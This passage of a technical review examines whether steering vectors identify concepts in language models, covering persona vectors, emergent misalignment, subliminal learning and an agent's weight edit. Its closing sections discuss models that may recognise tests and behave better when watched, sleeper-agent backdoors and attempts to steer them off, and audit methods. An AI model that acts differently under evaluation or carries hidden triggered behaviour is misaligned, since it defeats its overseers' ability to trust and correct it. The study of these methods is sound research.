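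Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference of means with the best edit they could train, which adds a trained vector at the chosen heads with a strength that depends on the current activation. They trained it to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones. The edit worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning across all the heads, and it often worked just as well at random heads. They next tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these worked as well as the fine-tuned model, even though probes at those five heads did not predict truth accurately.

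So the selected heads had looked special because the first edit was weak. A head whose activations carry little information about truth yields a noisy difference of means, which makes a poor steering vector, but the head could still influence truthfulness. The heads chosen by probes did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter more for the model's knowledge than for the text it generates, although they don't regard the advantage as firm evidence of this.

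The edits weren't fully local. Training restricted where the vector was added, but its strength was set by a weighted sum that could include every head in the same layer. An edit at a head with no information about truth could therefore use information from other heads in that layer. Even if the edits had been completely local, success at many heads wouldn't show that truthfulness has no direction, since all heads write to the residual stream and many of them may be able to push it along the same direction. The experiment undermines the inference that a concept is located wherever an edit succeeds. It also shows that a random control must get the same optimization as the candidate, because otherwise the comparison reflects differences in optimization as well as importance.

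### Many vectors with the same effect

A mathematical argument suggests that behavior can never single out one steering vector. For a small change to an activation *a*, a model's output scores *o* change almost linearly:

*o*(*a* + *αv*) ≈ *o*(*a*) + *αJv*,

where *J*, the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives that says how fast each score changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector *n* has no first-order effect, so that *Jn* = 0, then *J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*. Adding any multiple of *n* to the steering vector leaves the output the same. In the small network above, *J* is (0, 2, 1), so (0, 0, 1) and (7, 0, 1) have identical effects even though they are 82 degrees apart.

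Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, draw the general conclusion that steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that no amount of input and output data determines a unique one. The algebra is correct, but it assumes a vector that has no effect on any prompt. Because *J* changes from prompt to prompt, a vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. A language model also has far more output scores than activation entries, so a vector with exactly zero effect need not exist. The argument therefore depends on many directions having zero or negligible effect.

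Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that such directions fill about 94% of the middle-layer space in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in a small Qwen2.5 model. But they measured which directions the activations vary along, not which ones affect the output, and they acknowledge that they didn't check whether these are the same. They can differ, since the dormant number in Makelov and colleagues' network never varies but has the largest effect on the output. The sample of 200 prompts was also small. If each prompt supplied one activation, the activations could vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the estimate for a 4,096-dimensional space like Llama's would be close to or above 95% for almost any model.

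The behavioral tests used difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 contrast pairs. A random vector at right angles to *v* was added, and classifiers scored the steered texts. The effect was measured with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and values below 0.2 were treated as negligible. Averaged over ten random vectors per trait, *d* was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

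In a second test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, but *d* was only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath count the vectors as equivalent and take this as confirmation that many directions have the same effect.

Another explanation is that neither vector did much. If steering was too weak for the classifiers to detect, then *v*, its opposite and a random vector would all look equivalent. To rule this out, we need to know how far steered text differed from unsteered text on the same scale, but their tables only compare steered conditions with each other. A difference of 0.19 between two vectors would be impressively small if *v* shifted sentiment by a *d* of 2, but if *v* shifted it by only 0.2, the test couldn't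 have found a difference. Steering with −*v* would be an easy control, because a test that can't distinguish a vector from its opposite can't establish that any two vectors are equivalent.

The measurements of the raw output scores, which used a perpendicular vector of the same length as *v*, also fit poorly with equivalence. The first two columns give the size of the change in the scores for the next token.

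| Model and trait | Adding *v* | Then adding the perpendicular vector | Ratio to random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 0.71 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.47 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 0.54 |

In Qwen, the supposedly inert perpendicular vector moved the scores about as far as steering with *v* did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize the last column, which divides the perpendicular vector's effect by the effect of replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length, and they take ratios below 1 as support for equivalence. But a model equally sensitive in every direction would also give a ratio below 1, because replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one of them. The expected ratio is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Qwen's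 ratios are almost exactly that. Llama's ratios are lower, and *v* moved its scores more than the perpendicular vector did for all five traits, which suggests that Llama is more sensitive to the difference of means than to a random direction.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath changed the topic or genre of the prompts, some values of *d* were also far from negligible. The values for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 even on familiar prompts. They attribute this to noisier classifiers, but extra variation among the scores should by itself lower *d*, because *d* is calculated by dividing by that variation.

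Other studies give better evidence that many different vectors can work. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions that had clear effects despite being at right angles to the difference of means, and jacob g w reported in 2024 that one language model had multiple steering vectors for very similar behavior. The conclusion about behavior is therefore probably right, even though the tests above barely support it. A researcher who can see the activations can also choose among vectors with the same effect. The difference of means is the one that matches how activations differ between the two sets of texts, so it is the best choice as long as the texts differ only in the concept.

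### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's November 2026 counterexamples go further, because they cast doubt on whether one vector has a single meaning. One trained vector steers the model toward a different task at each of four lengths, which breaks the intensity requirement. The sum of two other vectors steers toward a task unrelated to either one's own, which breaks the addition requirement. The training rewards the desired responses and penalizes shifts in the model's probabilities. One task is to write with negative sentiment, which Hewitt chose because ordinary answers are already rather positive.

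Ordinary neurons can produce both results. Many artificial neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line, a function usually written max(0, *z*). Let *s* be the length of the added vector, and combine three such neurons:

*r*(*s*) = max(0, *s* − 1) − 2 max(0, *s* − 2) + max(0, *s* − 3).

The result is 1 when *s* is 2 and 0 when *s* is 1, 3 or 4. A second group with thresholds at 3, 4 and 5 responds to a length of 4 but not 2. If the two groups trigger different behaviors, the length of one vector determines which one occurs.

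For the second result, let *p* and *q* be the amounts of *v*₁ and *v*₂ in the activation. Three neurons are enough:

- Task 1 responds to max(0, *p* − *q*).
- Task 2 responds to max(0, *q* − *p*).
- Task 3 responds to max(0, *p* + *q* − 1).

Only the first is active with *v*₁ alone, and only the second is active with *v*₂ alone. With both, the first two cancel and only the third is active.

In this example, the activation is still an exact sum of its parts. Only the layers that read it are nonlinear, as they must be for a transformer to do much. A model could therefore store all its features as Olah describes and still respond to added vectors as Hewitt observed. This doesn't help much if the goal is to steer a model, since steering depends on the response. Hewitt also cites two studies in which steering several concepts at once did not work robustly, so combining vectors can cause problems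 even when the vectors weren't designed to cause them.

### Whether the vectors are natural

Hewitt challenged anyone who considers a difference of means more natural than these trained vectors to define what distinguishes the two in a way that excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

Under one candidate definition, a vector is natural for a concept if real activations move along it, by about the distance the intervention adds, when only that concept changes in the text. Hewitt's first vector would probably fail, because texts for four unrelated tasks would all have to differ from ordinary text along one line, at four separate distances. A good difference-of-means vector for sentiment should pass. Activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, and their average is near its center, where the activation for a clearly stated day never is, so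 steering toward that average would rightly fail. The definition doesn't guarantee a linear response, but it limits the question to the range of values that occur with real text, where linearity is most plausible.

Hewitt's results don't refute the weak hypothesis, and they refute the strong form only if the trained vectors count as features of the model. They do show that researchers can't assume that doubling an untested vector will double its effect, or that two vectors that work separately will work together, so researchers have to check each case.

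### Tests that would strengthen a causal claim

A direction that the model uses for a concept should work on texts unlike those that produced it. Joshi and colleagues list transfer across settings among the evidence that would justify treating a handle as a candidate variable. Transfer fails fairly often. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Daniel Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that vectors may work through spurious features of the prompt. If the desired answer were always option A, the vector could make the model favor the letter A, and moving the desired answer to option B would reveal this.

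Rival explanations should also predict different results in the new setting, as they did for the vector that strengthened whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire answers with behavior is a good example. Largely separate directions changed the answers and the behavior, so the case for calling either one the model's direction for risk is weak.

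The intervention's effect must also be specific to the concept. A vector that makes a model refuse may also make its answers terse, anxious or incoherent, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this. Researchers can measure unrelated behaviors at the same intervention strength. They can also look for a question on which the proposed concept and the closest alternative would push the answer in opposite directions, as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked whether a request to make a cake could cause harm. Joshi and colleagues also want evidence that interventions on the direction combine properly with the model's other computations. Hewitt's second experiment violates a similar property.

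A random control is useful only if it is as strong as the candidate direction. Khan and colleagues' emotion experiments showed that a control must change the activations by the same amount as the candidate, and Wang and Veitch showed that the two must also match in training. For a difference of means, a suitable control is the difference of means computed after shuffling the texts' labels, rescaled to the candidate's length. For a trained direction, it is another direction trained just as hard to produce the same output, at a place in the model where the concept should be absent.

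To test dose response, researchers vary the vector's strength and check that the effect grows steadily and reverses with the sign. Hewitt's first vector would fail this test because the task it induces changes as the vector gets longer. Researchers should report the range of strengths relative to the distance between the class means, since almost any vector will damage the text if it is long enough. The curve must also rise above its starting point. Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the strength from 0 to 3 and found that the curves with and without the perpendicular vector nearly overlapped, but two flat curves would also overlap.

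### Sensitivity to small changes

The last test measures how readily the model responds to a push along the direction, before we interpret the response. Under superposition, features overlap, so a push in a random direction interferes slightly with many of them. The model has to tolerate such interference to compute with overlapping features, so small random pushes should have little effect on later layers. A push along a direction that the model uses concentrates the change in one feature, so a smaller push should be enough to produce a response.

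Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B support this prediction. In an early layer, the experimenters rotated the last token's activation toward a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved. They computed differences of means for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female from thirty matched prompts on each side, and tested them on ten new prompts. They compared these with random directions, which were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts. This is a harder comparison than using random numbers, because such differences tend to lie along the directions in which activations vary most.

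The difference-of-means directions produced a response at much smaller angles than random directions did. Sparse autoencoder directions mostly behaved like random ones, even when the experimenters chose features that were strongly active on the prompt. The pattern held when they added vectors without fixing the length, when they measured the change in output probabilities, and when they intervened at layer 8 instead of layer 2. In Qwen, turning the activation by about 20 degrees, close to the angle at which the internal response peaked, made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin.

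This is the most direct evidence that models respond differently to some difference-of-means directions than to arbitrary ones, and it is a step toward the definition of naturalness that Hewitt asks for. Nobody trained the vectors to have a large effect, so the sensitivity doesn't come from searching for effective vectors. But the concepts are easy ones. Switching from English to Mandarin changes nearly every later token, and the direction for a subtler concept, such as honesty, might not stand out as clearly from random ones.

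Sensitivity also can't replace the other tests. In Makelov and colleagues' network, the output changes by 2 for each unit of the dormant number and by only 1 for each unit of the number that carries the signal, so a test of sensitivity alone would wrongly select the dormant number. That number fails a different test because it never varies with the input. A convincing case for a direction should show both that activations move along it when the concept changes in real text and that the model responds more to that movement than to an equal movement in another direction.

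## Directions found in recent and deployed models

Since 2025, researchers have used differences of means to explain model behavior that they did not design as a test of linearity, such as a change in a model's character after fine-tuning or persistent repetition in a small model's output. These cases are closer to ordinary use than templated film reviews are. But the correct direction is usually unknown, so confidence in each result depends heavily on whether anyone outside the original team has checked it.

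### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the automated method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A language model turns the description into instructions to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite. The target model then answers questions under both kinds of instruction, which produces the two sets of activations.

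Both sets contain an instruction, so the effect of merely receiving one should mostly cancel. However, a model that plays a sycophant on request may not resemble one that has become sycophantic through fine-tuning. To connect the two, a researcher can run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and measure

shift = *u* · (mean activation after − mean activation before),

where *u* is the persona vector scaled to length one. Chen and colleagues reported that this shift correlated strongly with how much of the trait the fine-tuned models showed.

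Such a correlation could arise even if the vector were not specific to its trait. If training on bad advice makes a model both more malicious and more likely to invent facts, a vector for malice will also predict how often it invents facts. Showing that the vector is specific therefore requires a clearly higher correlation with its own trait than with other traits.

Developers could use the projection to monitor a model's character, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced. The textbook also describes later work that combined vectors for the Big Five personality traits. That work used ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, but five would have been enough if the two ends were exact opposites in activation space.

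*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the same idea to a model's weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behavior and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. The resulting direction could modify traits such as sycophancy, and its effects often generalized further than those of activation steering. Preliminary evidence suggests that it can also reveal a worrying trait during training, before anyone finds an input on which the model behaves badly. This is a separate way to monitor traits, but it doesn't test whether the persona vector is right.

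### A direction shared by misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately trained misaligned models share a similar direction, and that removing the direction found in one model reduced misaligned behavior in others.

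The ablation result is stronger evidence than the similarity alone, because it shows that the direction affects behavior in models that weren't used to compute it. But the models were all trained from the same original model, so the direction was not found independently in each. The original model may already have had a direction for something like a malicious character, which each training set then strengthened. A direction for "text that a safety-trained model normally avoids" would also explain the result. Researchers can't directly compare directions between models with different origins, because their activation spaces have no common coordinates.

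### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then developed a preference for owls. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain most of the effect with a difference of means. Their teachers were copies of Qwen2.5-7B or a small Gemma 3 with an instruction such as "You love cats." They removed any output that mentioned the trait and trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Then they computed two vectors:

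- The teacher vector is the mean activation with the instruction minus the mean with a neutral one.
- The student vector is the trained student's mean activation minus the original model's, with a neutral instruction in both cases.

The student was trained only on the teacher's text, not its activations, yet the cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training. The cosine stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. This supports the claim behind persona vectors that fine-tuning can move a model along the direction that a prompt for the same trait produces.

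Interventions on the teacher had the clearest effects. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they added the vector instead of giving the instruction, the student still acquired the trait from the numbers. Replacing the student's projection along the student vector with the original model's value removed more than half of the new behavior. Some of the effect must lie elsewhere, and Blank and colleagues say that steering-vector distillation does not completely explain subliminal learning.

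The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, how well the teacher vector steered Qwen correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the student preferred the animal after training. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and those preferences did not transfer. The peacock vector steered well, but the student learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

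When the researchers steered a teacher with a random vector, the student's activations also moved in that direction, although no recognizable trait appeared. Such transfer is therefore not evidence that a vector represents a concept. The evidence that the cat vector relates to cats is its effect on the model's stated preferences.

The numbers can transmit the vector because adding it slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student with the same starting weights can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction. Steering Qwen with its own vectors improved its predictions of numbers Qwen had written. However, OLMo, an open model with different weights, predicted Qwen's numbers worse when steered with its own vector for the same trait.

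Across three models, students acquired the preference when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. Plain gradient descent also failed, because a few parameters with very large gradients drowned out the weak signal along the teacher vector. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, avoided this. Other researchers report success with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that.

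*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) steers the teacher with a chosen vector and compares that vector with the one the student learns. Few studies in this area have a known right answer to compare against. The paper treats learning as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student must infer the vector from its effects on the text. Suppose the true vector is (1, 1), and the model's output responds with strength 1 along the first dimension but only 0.01 along the second. The signal in the text is then (1, 0.01). If sampling error changes the signal to (1.01, 0.04), its direction changes by less than 2 degrees. But to recover the vector, the student must in effect divide by the two strengths, which gives (1.01, 4), about 31 degrees from the true vector.

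More data reduces the sampling error, which explains why subliminal learning takes so many examples. In the paper's experiments with a single training step, correcting for the unequal strengths substantially improved the recovered direction. A student may therefore accurately copy the parts of a vector that strongly affect its output but copy the other parts badly, so a modest cosine similarity with the teacher vector doesn't rule out a large shared effect.

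### A direction for repetition

GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that kept repeating itself, has had more outside checks than any other case here. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to improve Qwen's math without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

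Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra computed the looping direction, *u*, from only four pairs of short texts. It then changed the vectors *w* that individual neurons add to the residual stream in layers 15 and 19:

*w*′ = *w* − *α*(*u* · *w*)*u*.

With *α* = 1, the neuron writes nothing along *u*. With *α* = 6, it writes five times as much as it did before the edit, in the opposite direction. The table shows accuracy on the practice problems that Astra used to choose between edits.

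| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All neurons, *α* = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, *α* = 2 | 43% |
| All neurons, *α* = 3 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, *α* = 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

ZhiW and coauthors call the edit activation steering with a strength that depends on the activation, because it always pushes activations along *u*. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount each time, whereas the effect of this edit scales with how strongly the neuron fires. For example, if the edit changes what a neuron writes along *u* from 0.2 to −1 per unit of firing, it changes the activation by −1.2 when the neuron fires at 1 and by −3.6 when it fires at 3.

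This dependence is useful because the chosen neurons write more along *u* when the model is looping, so the edit is stronger when it is most needed. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that in layer 15 these neurons wrote an average of 0.098 along *u* on looping texts and 0.063 on finished ones, with a similar gap in layer 19.

Three outside tests of the edited model got similar results. A Hugging Face engineer measured 51.0% on MATH-500, Barry 50.9%, and Syed 55.7%, or 52.1% when counting only finished answers. The effect of this edit is well established, but it is less clear how reliably Astra can find such edits. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget of model runs. With a budget of 25, the edited model scored just 14.1% on MATH-500. Maier also criticizes the lack of a comparison with standard directional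 ablation. The first edit in the table is close to directional ablation. It removes everything the two layers' neurons write along *u*, but leaves whatever other layers write there.

Astra's short texts may have a smaller advantage over Qwen's own answers than ZhiW and coauthors found. Barry built a direction from Qwen's answers and got 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's direction under the same optimization. Barry contrasted tokens deep inside loops with tokens well before any loop and chose the strengths by solving an optimization problem, which may have made up for a noisier direction.

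Syed also found that the loops could be stopped by using gradient descent to train a small number of weights on Qwen's own correct answers. One such edit changed only four columns of weights in the first three layers and acted almost like adding a constant vector in each layer. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model raised accuracy from 11.5% to 45.8% on 96 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A closely related edit wrote vectors nearly at right angles to *u* and barely changed how closely looping activations aligned with *u*.

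Qwen can therefore stop looping without any change along Astra's direction *u*. It also finishes earlier with the gradient edit, with a median answer length under 1,200 tokens, compared with 23,000 for Astra's edit. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength gradient edit reached 62.2%, ten points above Astra's edit alone. We would not expect the combination to help so much if both edits switched off the same loop signal.

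Neither edit necessarily makes Qwen better at math in general. The unedited model scores 41% when it answers without a separate reasoning stage, so much of the apparent gain comes from letting it finish. Takehi and colleagues agree that their edit removes an obstacle but adds no ability, and Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

### Directions in developers' audits

Developers want to know whether a model thinks it is being tested, because a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. They can't find this out by counting finished answers. A researcher could compute a direction from test conversations and real ones, but test conversations tend to be tidier and less plausible, so the direction might track that artificiality whether or not the model infers that it is being tested.

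*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a second method, developed at Anthropic, for reading the same activations. The method uses two language models, both built from copies of the model under study. One turns an activation *h* into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small, so the explanation has to preserve information about the activation. Unlike a difference of means, the method doesn't require choosing a concept in advance.

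The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Both models first learn from summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8. An explanation could still omit or wrongly include a small but important component, such as suspicion of a test, without changing the score much.

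Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations repeatedly suggested that the user was really a Russian speaker. The explanations led the auditors to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language. They were useful here because the auditors could check them against the data.

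The researchers could not check suspicion of testing in that way. Suspicion appeared in the explanations more often for test conversations than for real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can identify suspicion the model doesn't express. The pattern supports this, but it could also arise if the activation encoded only that the text looks artificial. The explainer is also a language model, so it could infer suspicion of testing from that.

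In one steering experiment, Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, so they changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They turned the original and edited explanations back into activations and steered with the difference, in effect using the two explanations as a contrast pair. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The researchers also used steering, along with other methods, to check other explanations in the study.

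Agreement between an explanation and a direction helps rule out a problem with the contrast texts, but the two are not fully independent, because both use the same activations. The explanations also contain made-up details, such as naming a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. Claims that recur at neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

A better test used a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, so they knew the cause of its misalignment. AI agents with access to the explanations found that cause more often than agents using other methods. Anthropic ran this test itself, but it has released code, along with trained explainers for open models. Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

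Anthropic's earlier work built a probe to detect sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden bad behavior that a trigger sets off. In *Ghost Hunt*, outside researchers Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions behind that probe and used it to steer 16 open models that had such backdoors. It worked no better than random directions at switching the backdoors off. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone checking a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger. These results concern steering, so the original probe could still be good at detection.

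Concept injection is another way to address the lack of ground truth. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the experiment in late 2025. Researchers add a known concept's vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. A correct answer might show that the model can detect its own internal states, but a vector for "ocean" could also make the model more likely to mention the ocean without any such detection. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and found that explanations other than introspection could account for much of the apparent success. Outsiders can't inspect the models most likely to have the ability, so Shiller leaves it to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different.
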